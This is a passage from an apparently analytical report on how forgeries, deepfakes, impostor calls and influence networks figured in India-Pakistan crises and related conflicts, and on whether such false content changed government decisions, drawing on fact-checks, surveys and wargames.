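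*State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) cites an official who said the attempts had failed and were "not very sophisticated". Neither report explains who noticed the fraud or how. An earlier case, in which someone impersonated the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, is in some ways more troubling. The Wall Street Journal reported that the impostor seemed to have obtained the contacts from her personal phone. Someone with those contacts knows who is used to hearing from her informally, and those people are the least likely to ask for proof.

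A living leader can deny a public deepfake to everyone at once. The Rubio messages were private, so if one of the foreign ministers had believed a message and told nobody, Rubio would not have known to deny it. The call to Zardari was also private, and it could be denied only because Pakistan was frightened enough to telephone many other governments about it.

### The false quotes from Qatar

In May 2017 hackers broke into the website of Qatar's state news agency and planted fake remarks attributed to the country's emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani. The remarks had him praising Iran and the Palestinian group Hamas, and doubting that President Trump would last long in office. Qatar soon announced that the site had been hacked and that the emir had not made the remarks, but broadcasters in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) kept reporting them. On 5 June Saudi Arabia, the UAE,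 Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations with Qatar and closed their land, sea and air routes to it. The rupture lasted until January 2021.

The forgery may not have caused the rupture, because the governments that broke with Qatar may never have believed it. They had quarrelled with Qatar for years over its support for Islamist movements and its television network, Al Jazeera, and three of them had withdrawn their ambassadors in 2014. In July 2017 the Washington Post reported that, according to US intelligence officials, senior figures in the UAE had discussed the planned hack the day before it happened. The UAE denied any involvement.

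If the Post's sources were right, the UAE already knew the quotes were false when it punished Qatar. Call-back procedures and forensic laboratories would not have helped, because they protect only governments that want to know the truth. The UAE would also have been a party to the quarrel rather than a third party, so the affair would resemble the faked pretext Kahn described.

### Forged documents and satellite images

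Forged documents can do the most damage when they are secret. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome papers that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. An analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau suspected them almost immediately, but the International Atomic Energy Agency did not receive copies until February 2003. It quickly found mistakes that were easy to check, including a letter dated 2000 that bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years earlier. On 7 March the agency's head told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic, less than two weeks before the United States and its allies invaded Iraq.

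The forged Niger papers were only one part of the case for war, and Britain said it had other evidence about Niger. But the United States had four months to show the papers to outside experts, so lack of time does not explain the delay in doing so. The forged resignation letter that Indian channels aired after Pahalgam had similarly basic mistakes, which BOOM could expose because it could see the letter.

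Governments also publish documents to justify what they have already done. In March 2022, according to DFRLab, Russia said it had obtained papers proving that Ukraine had been preparing to invade its own eastern regions. Russian troops had already been in Ukraine for weeks. A military order is particularly hard for outsiders to judge, because the army that supposedly wrote it holds the only reliable file copy and has a strong motive to deny a damaging order even if it is genuine.

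Satellite images seem more authoritative than leaked papers, partly because few people know how to read them. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Russia's defence ministry released satellite pictures that supposedly showed Ukrainian missile launchers on the move. The investigative group Bellingcat compared them with commercial images of the same places and concluded that the ministry had given false dates and altered the pictures. Analysts at the Middlebury Institute in California also found signs of heavy editing. A Dutch court later held that the missile came from a Russian-made launcher in territory that pro-Russian separatists controlled.

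AI now makes it easier to produce a plausible aerial image, but the main obstacle to using one against a military is still that a government with its own satellites can photograph the place again. The forger in Johnson's scenario of invented missile movements would therefore have to fool the victim before the next satellite passes overhead, or act when clouds would block its view. Everyone else can check a picture against archived images sold by commercial companies, though the public analysis of the MH17 pictures took many months.

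### The radiation leak that nobody measured

On 13 May 2025, three days after the ceasefire, X users began sharing a letter in which Pakistan's climate change ministry appeared to confirm a radiation leak in the north of the country. The letter seemed to support a rumour that India had hit a nuclear weapons store at Kirana Hills. One post sharing it had more than 453,800 views by the time Soch Fact Check examined it. The post also included screenshots of supposed local residents who had been told to evacuate, and an animation of a nuclear explosion. According to Alt News' *Viral memo confirming radiation leak in Pakistan is fake*, those who shared the letter included Amitabh Chaudhary, whose name was on the viral AI image of the ruined Rawalpindi stadium. The Indian site OpIndia ran a story about the letter while admitting that it "could well be fake".

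The letter was a poor forgery. It was attributed to a nonexistent "National Radiological Safety Division", mentioned a nonexistent hospital, and gave the time of the leak as "24-55 hours". The star in the government's emblem had eight points instead of five. Soch Fact Check thought the errors looked AI-generated, which is likely but unproven. A physicist told Alt News that indium-192, the radioactive source named in the letter, is not available in the sealed form described. The forger had probably confused it with iridium-192, which hospitals use to treat cancer.

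On 13 May the rumour came up at a US State Department briefing, where a reporter asked whether Washington had sent a team to Pakistan because of the reported leaks. The spokesman replied, "I have nothing to preview on that at this time." An official might say this whether he knew nothing or was hiding something, so people who believed the rumour could take it as a hint. The day before, an Indian air marshal had denied that India had hit Kirana Hills, but in doing so he thanked journalists for telling him that the place housed nuclear installations.

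Pakistan's climate ministry disowned the letter on 14 May, saying that the language and style were not its own, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *Fact-check* (2025). The next day, the IAEA told Indian journalists who had asked that, "based on information available to the IAEA", there had been no leak or release from any Pakistani nuclear facility, as The Wire's *No radiation leak or release from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* reports. The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025) carried the same statement via an Indian news agency.

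The IAEA's wording is careful because the agency depends on others for much of what it knows. Pakistan's nuclear regulator, PNRA, runs a 24-hour centre that must notify the IAEA and foreign authorities of a nuclear accident. The convention that imposes this duty does not require countries to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors do not visit Pakistan's weapons sites. Doubters could therefore say that the IAEA was repeating what Pakistan had told it.

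Radiation readings offer a more independent check, because a large release drifts across borders and monitoring stations can detect it. The IAEA relied on this in March 2026, during the war with Iran, when it could not make direct contact after the attacks. Its director general reported that networks in neighbouring countries showed no rise in radiation, according to *IAEA* (2026), published by the Dutch nuclear regulator, ANVS. Normal readings abroad cannot rule out a small leak inside a tunnel or prove that India missed Kirana Hills. Soch Fact Check left open whether India had hit the site.

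Pakistan's leaders were the least likely to believe the letter, since they could ask their own staff at the site. India and the United States were more likely to be deceived. During the fighting, an Indian government that believed the letter might have thought Pakistan's arsenal was damaged and taken more risks, or expected Pakistan to retaliate for a nuclear attack it had not suffered. One official denial took a day and another took two, and the fighting had lasted less than four days.

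### Checks that fail under pressure

If Dawn's investigators were right that one man made all the calls of November 2008, the calls were a rough test of three governments. Indian officials offered to call the supposed president back and began verifying his identity. The State Department's operations centre stopped the caller before he reached Rice, and the White House switchboard received what a US official called a "clearly suspicious" call and did not pass it to President Bush. Only Pakistan put him through. Pakistan's procedure was as good as the others on paper, but staff could waive it and did so because they thought the situation was urgent. Crises nearly always seem urgent, so a check that staff can skip in an emergency offers the least protection during a crisis.

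The Americans had the advantage of not expecting an attack. A Pakistani official that night would have known that keeping the real Indian foreign minister waiting might lose the last chance to prevent a war. A procedure for checking calls therefore has to verify genuine callers quickly as well as stop false ones. Pakistan added new filters for high-level calls afterwards. How the two governments authenticate official calls today depends on their hotlines.

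Some checks take time however well officials prepare, because a satellite has to pass overhead, a foreign minister has to come to the phone, or an agency in Vienna has to ask its members what they know. Checking whether the other side's forces are moving is faster and is probably the best protection against a fake threat, because a forger who can imitate a minister's voice still cannot make an army mobilise. In 2008 Menon could point out that India had moved no troops. That check would have helped little on the night of 9 May 2025, when both sides were already attacking and a false warning of another strike would have matched what the radar was showing.

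## Who made the false content, and what outside states did

Fact-checkers debunked the fake Chaudhry admission but did not establish who made it. The same is true of most false material from 2019 and 2025. Researchers have mainly been able to study the accounts that spread it. Those behind the accounts include the two governments and their supporters, outside states, militants, and people who post for money or attention.

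The same fake could come from an Indian partisan trying to cheer up other Indians or from an outsider trying to provoke escalation between the two states, and people who see it may be unable to tell which.

### Two networks of fake accounts

The most detailed study of organised activity in the 2025 crisis is *Influence Operations and Conflict Escalation in South Asia*, by Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence about online threats. The company found two influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert efforts to shape what an audience believes. It named the pro-Indian one Hidden Charkha and the pro-Pakistani one Khyber Defender.

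Hidden Charkha had over 900 fake accounts and had been active since at least 2021. Many used AI-generated faces as profile pictures. Some of the busiest accounts hid part of the face behind a veil or the corner of a building, probably to make the AI harder to spot. Others posed as news outlets or fact-checkers. Khyber Defender had over 300 accounts, had been active since at least 2020, and gained many followers from groups of users who agree to follow one another.

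Hidden Charkha accounts blamed Pakistan within two hours of the Pahalgam killings, and Khyber Defender accounts started posting the hashtag #indianfalseflag that evening. Once the fighting began, both networks praised their own side's strikes as precise and restrained, and exaggerated the damage hackers had done. One Khyber Defender account claimed that 70% of India's northern power grid had been compromised. At the peak, the networks published more than 1,000 posts a day.

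Much of their AI content was not meant to look real. Khyber Defender posted pictures of Pakistani F-16s in the style of old war posters, and Hidden Charkha made images with the slogan "All Eyes on Poonch" for foreign audiences. The forgeries most likely to mislead a military officer were documents. From 28 April, Khyber Defender accounts spread a supposed leak from India's defence headquarters about low morale and desertion. On 5 May, two days before India's first strikes, they spread another, claiming that careless storage had made a regiment's BrahMos cruise missiles unreliable. An anonymous pro-Pakistan account had already posted at least one of these documents, so the network probably did not make it. The missile document endangered Pakistan as much as India, because a Pakistani officer who believed it would have underestimated India's missiles just before India attacked.

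To find out who ran Hidden Charkha, Recorded Future examined when its accounts had posted over the previous two years. The accounts posted during office hours in India's time zone, with a break from noon to one. That suggests paid staff, but they could have worked for a ministry, a political party or a private contractor, and Recorded Future could not name an organisation. It had better evidence about who ran Khyber Defender. Many posts carried the logo of Team 64, a company and activist group in Pakistan's Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province, and some accounts said they were posting on its behalf.

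Recorded Future could not establish that either government supervised or controlled the network supporting it. It judged both networks "almost certainly aligned" with government policy, mainly because of what they posted. Khyber Defender's accounts supported Imran Khan while he was Pakistan's prime minister and turned against him after he lost office in April 2022. This is good evidence of alignment, but it does not establish government control, because volunteers who support whoever is in power would have done the same.

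Recorded Future concluded that both networks almost certainly failed to shape public opinion. Few real users engaged with their posts, which mostly reached people who already agreed, and the obviously AI-generated images probably damaged their credibility. A single X user got far more attention with the AI image of the ruined Rawalpindi stadium. The networks could still have had some effect despite the low engagement. Khyber Defender accounts boasted of pushing hashtags into Pakistan's top trends, where people who never saw the original posts could come across them.

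### Partisans and people who post for money

Most accounts that spread falsehoods in India seem to belong to real people. Shafin and Carbunar (2025), in *Duplicating Deceit*, studied 5,493 accounts that had posted copies of false claims debunked by Alt News between April 2020 and April 2022. Detection software classified only 44 (0.8%) as bots. Twitter had verified 213, at a time when users could not buy verification. The researchers also identified 1,366 accounts that repeatedly posted the same text as each other. Of these, 79 had ties to the ruling BJP and 73 to the opposition Congress party.

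The true share of bots was probably higher, because Shafin and Carbunar set a strict threshold and left out accounts that Twitter had already suspended. Real people can also take part in a coordinated campaign.

Some people make false content for a living. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in India and Taiwan, including Indian influencers and political consultants who make AI content. These creators mostly wanted to persuade people rather than deceive them, and they often made their use of AI obvious because they feared legal trouble or losing future work. Foreign states came up as producers of propaganda only in Taiwan. In India the producers were political campaigns, groups of anonymous trolls, influencers and "content farms", which build up large audiences to sell or to earn advertising money.

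The Indian interviews took place in June 2024, just after a general election, so they may be weak evidence of who becomes active in a war. Daepp and colleagues point out that fear of the law or of a bad reputation does little to restrain people who are abroad or use disposable accounts.

The clearest example of fake war content made for money comes from the 2026 war with Iran. The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* explains that X pays eligible users a share of the advertising revenue from their posts. On 4 March, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, wrote that the company had found a man in Pakistan running 31 accounts that posted AI war videos. All 31 were hacked accounts, and their names had changed to "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on 27 February, around the time the war began.

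X also found accounts run from Pakistan that posed as Israeli, under names such as "IDF Girl". Asked about the motive, Bier replied, "In 99 per cent of cases, it's just people looking to game monetization," according to IANS's *X exposes Pakistani operator running 31 accounts*. Bier was well placed to judge because X knows whom it pays, but his figure came from an offhand reply on social media, not a published count. X then stopped paying users for undisclosed AI war videos, though 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage* notes that users could still post them.

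These accounts show how easily people can blame the wrong government. ThePrint's *Deluge of AI-generated Iran war videos from Pakistan* describes accounts that imitated both Iranian and Israeli users. If Bier was right, someone who trusted the account names would have wrongly blamed Iran or Israel, and someone who discovered where the accounts were based might have wrongly blamed Pakistan's government.

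There seem to be no comparable findings for May 2025. One account that posted an AI image of the Rawalpindi stadium was called IPL2025Auction, after India's cricket league. Its owner may have been more interested in attracting an audience than in the war, but this is only a guess based on the name.

### The campaign against the Rafale

The best-known accusation against an outside state is that China tried to discredit the French-built Rafale after the fighting in May 2025. Pakistan's Chinese-made J-10s shot down at least one Rafale, the first known to be lost in combat.

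In July 2025 French officials described their suspicions of China to the Associated Press, whose story The Independent published as *France says China used embassies to undermine sales of French fighter jet*. A French intelligence service had concluded that defence attachés at Chinese embassies were telling other countries that India's Rafales had performed badly, and were promoting Chinese weapons instead. France learned of this lobbying, which requires no forged material, from the countries the attachés approached.

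The French officials also described an online campaign that used manipulated pictures of wreckage, AI-generated content and video game footage. French researchers found more than 1,000 accounts that were created as the fighting broke out and promoted the idea that Chinese technology was superior. But the officials told the Associated Press that they had not been able to link the campaign directly to the Chinese government. China's defence ministry called the accusations "pure groundless rumors and slander".

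France has a commercial interest in the Rafale's reputation, so its claims call for some caution. Pakistan's supporters had their own reasons to mock the aircraft. Khyber Defender accounts did so, and Cyabra describes a network of fake anti-Rafale accounts as pro-Pakistan and pro-Iran. They later promoted the JF-17, a fighter that Pakistan flies.

The accusation became much more definite in November. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), as quoted by The Week, originally said that China had run the campaign "using fake social media accounts to propagate AI images of supposed 'debris'". The commission, which advises the US Congress, later issued an erratum changing the text to say that China was "disseminating mislabeled photographs purported to be downed Rafales and video game clips".

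The erratum changed several other details. The original wording still appears in news reports, including ThePrint's *China ran disinfo campaign against Rafale jets post-Op Sindoor* and *China ran campaign to discredit French Rafale fighter* (2025), a Reuters story published by Arab News.

| | Original text | Corrected text |
|---|---|---|
| China's role | "Initiated" the campaign | "Actively participated in" it |
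| Material | AI images and video game images | Mislabelled photographs and video game clips |
| Fake accounts | China used them | Not mentioned |
| Source of the claim | French intelligence | French intelligence no longer cited |
| Aircraft China wanted to sell | J-35 | J-10 |
| Indonesia's Rafale purchase | China persuaded Indonesia to halt it | China reportedly tried and failed |

AI fakes of Rafale wreckage may well have circulated, since the French officials had mentioned AI-generated content. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission withdrew only the claim that China had used fake accounts to spread them. The evidence for the corrected version is not especially strong either. One source the commission added is a 7 May post by China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reporting that at least three Indian jets had crashed. That number may have been about right, since the head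 of the French air force later said he had seen evidence of three Indian losses.

The original version spread widely. The Indian news agency IANS reported it on the day of publication in *China behind disinformation campaign after Operation Sindoor*, and The Tribune followed four days later with *China ran disinformation campaign to hinder Rafale sales*. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, repeated the claim about AI images on 26 November in *From AI To Chips* (2025). Kerala Kaumudi went further in *China ran disinformation campaign to hinder Rafale sales to India* (2025), reporting that the American report had found Pakistan's claim to have downed Rafales to be false. In fact, the commission had written that three Indian jets were reportedly shot down and might not all have been Rafales.

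The erratum has no date, so these outlets may have accurately reported the text as it stood at the time. Scroll.in's *US government takes note of ‘Chinese disinformation campaign’ against Rafale* did point out that the commission had relied on articles and information already available. Readers who had seen the French allegations in July could easily have mistaken the American report for independent confirmation.

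China's alleged motive was to sell aircraft. Indonesia confirmed in October 2025 that it was buying 42 J-10s, and the commission suggests that disinformation may have influenced the decision. But the J-10 really had shot down a Rafale, which was good advertising even without disinformation. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, thought China might also want to limit Western influence in Asia.

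Neither motive required India and Pakistan to keep fighting, but a fake picture of a burning Rafale might still have angered Indians during the conflict, whatever the person who posted it wanted. China supplies most of Pakistan's weapons and, according to reports cited by ThePrint, may have given Pakistan live intelligence during the conflict, so it was not neutral. But the commission wrote that calling the conflict a "proxy war" would overstate China's role as an instigator.

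### Did any outsider want a war?

No published evidence shows that an outside state or group used false content in 2019 or 2025 to start or intensify fighting between India and Pakistan. An attempt could have gone undetected, because researchers have concentrated on the two countries themselves and a competent provocation would look like the work of one of them.

The closest documented case is the invented Israeli threat that provoked a tweet from Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, in 2016. Israel Hayom's *How Iran spreads disinformation around the world* (2018), a republished Reuters investigation, found that AWD News, which published the story, was part of an influence operation based in Tehran. Reuters linked more than 70 websites to the operation because they shared phone numbers or addresses with an online agency there, or published its material. An analyst at the cybersecurity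 company FireEye also linked AWD News to the operation, according to The Express Tribune's *Iranian fake news website provoked Khawaja Asif to threaten Israel* (2018). Reuters could not determine whether Iran's government was behind the sites. Asif learned of the Iranian connection only when Reuters contacted him, almost two years after his tweet.

The operation was foreign to both countries and hid its identity, but there is no evidence that whoever wrote the story wanted a war. The network regularly published material hostile to Israel, and the aim may only have been to make Israel look dangerous. AWD News had only about 12,000 visitors a month, so its operators are unlikely to have counted on a defence minister reading it.

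Pakistan has accused Indians of attempting something similar. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, false reports claimed that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons against Israel on Iran's behalf. EDMO's *The First AI War* describes AI-generated videos of trucks supposedly delivering some of 750 Pakistani ballistic missiles to Iran. Pakistan's foreign and defence ministers quickly denied any such plans, according to Dawn's *Disinfo on nuclear backing for Iran swiftly dispelled*.

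A senior Pakistani security official blamed Indian social media activists, who he said were "trying to drag Pakistan into a war it has no part in". If he was right, the activists were a third party trying to provoke escalation between Pakistan and Israel. He claimed to have clear evidence, but The Media Line's *Pakistan Denies Rumors of Nuclear Strike Against Israel* does not present any.

There is little sign that militants used forgeries to set the Indian and Pakistani armies against each other in 2025, though they have an obvious motive to do so. The best evidence that they did comes from a Telegram channel allegedly run by the Resistance Front, which published the group's denial that it had carried out the Pahalgam attack. From 30 May the channel also published documents, supposedly from India's foreign intelligence agency, which claimed that India had organised the attack. Recorded Future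 thinks the documents were probably fake.

The documents appeared almost three weeks after the ceasefire and shifted the blame from the group to India, so they were more likely meant to protect the group than to restart the fighting. The hoax call to President Zardari in 2008 is a more likely example of an attempt to provoke fighting, if a jailed militant really made it.

### Accusations by the two governments

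In July 2026, during protests in India over a leaked university entrance exam, Indian officials said they had found nearly 20 videos of soldiers criticising the government. IANS's *Intelligence Agencies Warn of Deepfake Campaign Targeting Army* (2026) reports that they suspected many of the videos circulating were misleading or fabricated. A summary above the article names Pakistan's ISI as a suspect, but the article itself makes a much weaker claim about the new videos. The unnamed officials do not rule out a foreign role in them, and accuse the ISI only of backing propaganda accounts in 2025.

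The officials noted that the uploaders deleted the videos within hours, apparently to hide the source. A Pakistani agent might do this, but so might an Indian who feared arrest. Investigators had not identified the people in the videos either, so some of the soldiers could have been real. The Indian government would have reason to dismiss genuine criticism from its own troops as a Pakistani deepfake.

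Pakistan makes similar accusations. In March 2026 its state news agency, the Associated Press of Pakistan, reported in *Disinfo campaign busted* that Indian and Afghan operators were posing as Iranians online and accusing Pakistan of betraying Iran by carrying oil for its enemies. This report, like the Indian officials' statements, is a claim by one side. Either could be true, since X had found accounts claiming false nationalities that same month.

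Social media companies can see login and payment records that outsiders cannot, but even they struggle with attribution. When Reuters asked about the Iranian network in 2018, a Twitter spokeswoman said that "clear attribution is very difficult", and Facebook could not yet link all the websites' accounts to the Iranian activity it had found earlier. Two months after the fighting, French officials still had no proof that Beijing was involved in the online Rafale campaign. In a four-day conflict, leaders would have to decide how to respond to a forgery long before anyone could reliably tell them who made it.

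## Whether false content has changed decisions in a crisis

No published account of the 2019 or 2025 crisis appears to trace a military order to a false report. South Asia's clearest case is from November 2008, when Pakistan put its air force on its highest alert after a hoax caller threatened President Zardari. Researchers have counted posts and views in detail for the two later crises, but they know much less about how false content affected the people who saw it, and almost nothing about how it affected the people giving orders.

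### What the crisis histories record

The histories of May 2025 describe leaders who disagreed about the meaning of real events. McClafferty concludes that most of the escalation was deliberate and that misperception made it worse. India says it used the DGMO hotline on 7 May to tell Pakistan that it was hitting only terrorist infrastructure, and Indian analysts say India was ready to stop if Pakistan did not respond. Pakistan saw strikes across the international border as an escalation whatever India intended. The two governments did not need false content to misjudge each other. The Stimson Center found that both tried to calibrate their actions but were sometimes surprised by the other's choices.

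The 2019 crisis peaked on the evening of 27 February, when India and Pakistan reportedly exchanged missile threats (Wheeler, Sooi and colleagues, 2026, *Addressing Future Nuclear Crisis Scenarios in South Asia through a Responsibility-Based Approach*). By then Pakistan really was holding an Indian pilot. Both governments could learn about the air battle from their own pilots and radars, so they probably learned nothing from the old cockpit footage circulating online.

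President Trump and India's army chief have given different accounts of how close India and Pakistan came to nuclear war in 2025, though neither was talking about a forgery. "I think it could have been a bad nuclear war," Trump said after the ceasefire, in a remark quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, said in January 2026 that Pakistan's operations chief had raised no nuclear threat, according to The Tribune. Trump wants credit for stopping a war, and India wants to show that it can strike Pakistan without risking a nuclear one.

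Some researchers claim that false content made the fighting worse. Khan and colleagues write that online disinformation "fed into real-world escalation", meaning that it shaped public opinion and diplomatic narratives. They cite journalists who argue that people timed falsehoods to raise tensions and justify retaliation. The timing may indicate what the people posting wanted, but it cannot show that either government acted as they wanted.

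Effects on ordinary people are easier to document. On 7 May a student in New Delhi panicked when television reported a Pakistani strike on her home town, Sopore, according to South Asian Voices, an online magazine run by the Stimson Center. Television coverage also prompted at least one official decision, though not a military one. India's home ministry warned that dramatised coverage could desensitise citizens and hamper the emergency services.

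The lack of a documented case is only moderately reassuring. Governments keep records of these decisions secret, and few officials would volunteer that a fake had fooled them. But some of the most dramatic falsehoods were unlikely to deceive the people who would have had to respond. Pakistan's navy, which would have had to retaliate if Karachi port had been destroyed, could see that the port was intact.

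### Invented victories

False claims of victory could, in principle, help to end a war. In *Nuclear Crisis Management for the Information Age*, the American nuclear strategy specialists Stephen Cimbala and Adam Lowther list a face-saving exit among the requirements for managing a nuclear crisis. They give the example of President Kennedy, who ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by promising not to attack Cuba, which gave the Soviet leader something to show for his retreat. An invented victory offers a similar exit without killing anyone. Indians who believed the false claim that their navy had destroyed Karachi port had less reason to demand its destruction.

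Withholding information can work in the same way. In 2016, when India announced that it had raided militant camps across the Line of Control, Pakistan denied that any raid had happened. A speaker in the Stimson Center's panel discussion *Disinformation and Crisis Escalation in South Asia* (2022) argued that Pakistan withholds information partly to avoid public pressure to act against India.

Others think that false claims of victory make it harder to stop fighting. Experts cited by The Japan Times said that false or unverifiable claims of military success had worsened tensions in May 2025. South Asian Voices warns that such claims inflame the public and can push leaders into uncompromising positions even when a peaceful way out exists. People who have heard all night that the enemy is collapsing may well ask why their government agreed to a ceasefire.

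The order of events in 2025 does not settle whether false content changed decisions. Indian channels broadcast their biggest false reports of victory on the night of 8 May, and the two sides were bombing each other's air bases by the early hours of 10 May, so the reports did not bring a quick end to the fighting. But both governments stopped fighting that evening, despite any appetite for further fighting the broadcasts had created.

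False reports of victory that help to end one crisis could still make the next one worse. BASIC, the London think tank that published McClafferty's study, argues that India came out of the 2025 crisis believing it could strike deeper and faster, and Pakistan believing it could respond more quickly and confidently. Some of that confidence rests on real events, such as the downing of a Rafale. Officers who also believe the false reports will be overconfident.

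### Surveys of public opinion

A falsehood could affect a leader indirectly by making the public angrier, but only if it creates or increases public demand for escalation.

Some evidence suggests that people in Pakistan want their leaders to escalate when provoked. *Public Opinion and Crisis Behavior in a Nuclearized South Asia* describes an experiment with 1,823 people in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. When an adversary provoked Pakistan, respondents were more supportive of a leader who escalated than of one who backed down, even when the leader had made no earlier threat that he would be embarrassed to abandon. They were also more likely to support escalation if the leader was a soldier rather than a civilian.

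The evidence that falsehoods increase this demand is much weaker. Mir and Siddiqui (2022), in *Losing Facts to Fiction*, report an experiment within a face-to-face survey of 1,500 Pakistanis. About a third saw tweets praising Pakistan from a fake account in the name of Katherine George, supposedly a Western traveller. Another third saw the same tweets along with evidence that the account was fake, and the rest saw tweets about nonpolitical news. The researchers then asked about several political issues, including policy towards India. The fake tweets had little measurable effect on the answers, and the correction made no tangible difference.

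This was a mild test because the tweets promoted scenery, tourism and the treatment of women rather than reporting an Indian attack. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a shift smaller than about six percentage points. Many respondents may also have had little room to become more hostile. In the researchers' earlier telephone survey, 79% chose the highest of ten levels of anger towards Pakistan's enemies.

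Rumours that accuse somebody of a crime may have more influence. *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism*, by Badrinathan, Chauchard and Siddiqui, reports face-to-face experiments in Pakistani Punjab and the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. Corrections that made rumours less credible reduced support for vigilante violence, even among people who distrusted the group the rumours were about. A false report of an atrocity by the other army would be more like those rumours than like tweets about scenery. But supporting a mob in one's own district is different from supporting an air strike, and the rumours concerned minorities at home.

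In *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)*, Khare, Shin and Singhal (2026) used an AI model to classify 305,217 comments by sentiment and kind of argument. The mix was almost the same after Pulwama as during the fighting of May 2025, although AI fakes had become far more common in between. This suggests that people react mainly to the events themselves, but the evidence is weak because the researchers did not measure exposure to false content and nearly all the comments were in English.

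Surveys can show how much pressure a prime minister might expect, but not how one would react. Respondents answer alone, without intelligence staff or responsibility for the result.

### Wargames

Wheeler and colleagues describe two crisis simulations that BASIC ran in Bahrain in February 2026 with Indian and Pakistani participants. One team governed "Yellow", a country much like India, and the other governed "Purple", a country much like Pakistan. Each team had eight roles, including a head of government, ministers and a senior military officer. Each game began with an explosion in Yellow's capital and a Yellow air strike on Purple, then ran for four rounds. In the second game the Indians played Purple and the Pakistanis played Yellow.

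In the third round of the second game, the Indians playing Purple planted a false story with the BBC and Reuters. In the story, nuclear missile submarines belonging to "Red", the game's version of China, had appeared in a Purple port, and Red and Purple crews were training together. This alarmed Yellow more than anything else Purple had done. Yellow's senior officer spoke of an "imminent risk" of a nuclear attack by Purple.

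The teams agreed on a ceasefire in the next round. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that the players had begun to fear the crisis itself more than each other. If so, the false story may have helped to stop the fighting by frightening people. But Purple had also deployed short-range nuclear weapons and set off an electromagnetic pulse over a Yellow city, and each side had hit the other's oil refineries. There was no parallel game in which Purple told the truth, so nobody can separate the effect of the lie from the effects of the attacks.

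The ceasefire also supports the argument that claims of victory help leaders stop fighting. Purple's leader said, "we have enough to build a narrative of victory", and Yellow's senior officer thought both publics would be satisfied. Each side grudgingly accepted that the other would also claim victory. In the first game, Purple ran a campaign to disprove Yellow's boast that it had intercepted 80% of Purple's strikes, and the game ended without a ceasefire. A boast may make it easier for one government to stop fighting but humiliate the other, particularly when both publics can understand it.

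Hostile media also led one player, a minister in Purple's government, to suggest cyberattacks on Yellow's media centres. Purple's leader worried that Yellow's nationalist press was forcing Yellow's government to escalate. The organisers had planted some of the hostile statements to create public pressure. They also ruled out accidents and outside mediation, so the games cannot show how often a real crisis would go the same way.

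*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), a much larger American study, used games with 580 players to examine how cyber threats, rather than false news, affect nuclear decisions. The players worked in teams of four to six, each acting as a national security cabinet, according to the Hoover Institution. Because each team decided together, the more useful sample size is the number of teams, roughly 100 to 145. Fear that an enemy might have hacked their nuclear systems gave players no immediate incentive to strike first. Schneider and colleagues saw more danger in teams' overconfidence that they could hack the enemy, which encouraged attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. If the same is true of forgeries, one that makes leaders certain may be more dangerous than one that confuses them.

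Games and surveys can also produce different results on the same question. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compared a survey experiment with a wargame on whether nuclear weapons designed for limited use make escalation more likely. The survey suggested that they did, but the effect was smaller in the game. Surveys may therefore overstate how readily people would escalate when they have to deal with an opponent's response. But wargame players don't face real consequences either, such as deaths, angry voters or a court martial.

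### When people take true evidence for a fake

The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. AI increases it because people now know convincing fakes exist. In a crisis, the best defence against a forgery is for the real person to appear and deny it, but the denial may look fake too.

During the 2026 war with Iran, a rumour spread that Benjamin Netanyahu had died, and people dismissed real footage of him as AI-generated. This was close to a liar's dividend but not one in the strict sense, because the people who rejected the footage were mostly ordinary social media users, and Netanyahu wanted everyone to believe it. It still shows that a true correction can fail during a war because people think it is fake.

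There seems to be no comparable case from the India-Pakistan crises of 2019 and 2025. Governments had older ways to avoid awkward facts. India did not admit losing any aircraft until three weeks after the 2025 ceasefire, and it temporarily blocked The Wire after the news site published a story citing Pakistan's claim to have shot one down. The disputed July 2026 videos of Indian soldiers would be an example of the liar's dividend only if they were genuine.

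People also reject true information even when AI is not involved. In Mir and Siddiqui's telephone survey, only 22% of respondents believed the true claim that India gave thousands of medical visas to Pakistanis, while 44% thought it was inaccurate and the rest did not answer. Those with hawkish views on India were especially likely to disbelieve it. A genuine Indian offer to stop fighting could meet the same suspicion. In the second Bahrain game, Yellow discussed whether Purple's real ceasefire offer was a trap, and one minister proposed "one more hit" before accepting it. The team decided against the attack but kept its forces on high alert.

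### A worked example

Arithmetic can show how the five links between a forgery and a decision combine. The figures here are invented and do not estimate the real risk. Suppose that a forgery has:

- a 0.3 chance of reaching people who matter
- a 0.3 chance that they believe it, if it reaches them
- a 0.5 chance that they then blame the rival government
- a 0.2 chance that any correction comes too late
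- a 0.1 chance that the uncorrected mistake changes a decision

Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance that one forgery succeeds is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100. For 100 such forgeries with independent outcomes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0009)¹⁰⁰, or about 8.6%. Success here means that the forgery changes some decision, such as whether to bomb another air base, not that it leads to nuclear war.

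| Change to the invented figures | Chance per forgery | Chance of at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0009 | 8.6% |
| Late correction is half as likely | 0.00045 | 4.4% |
| Belief is twice as likely | 0.0018 | 16.5% |
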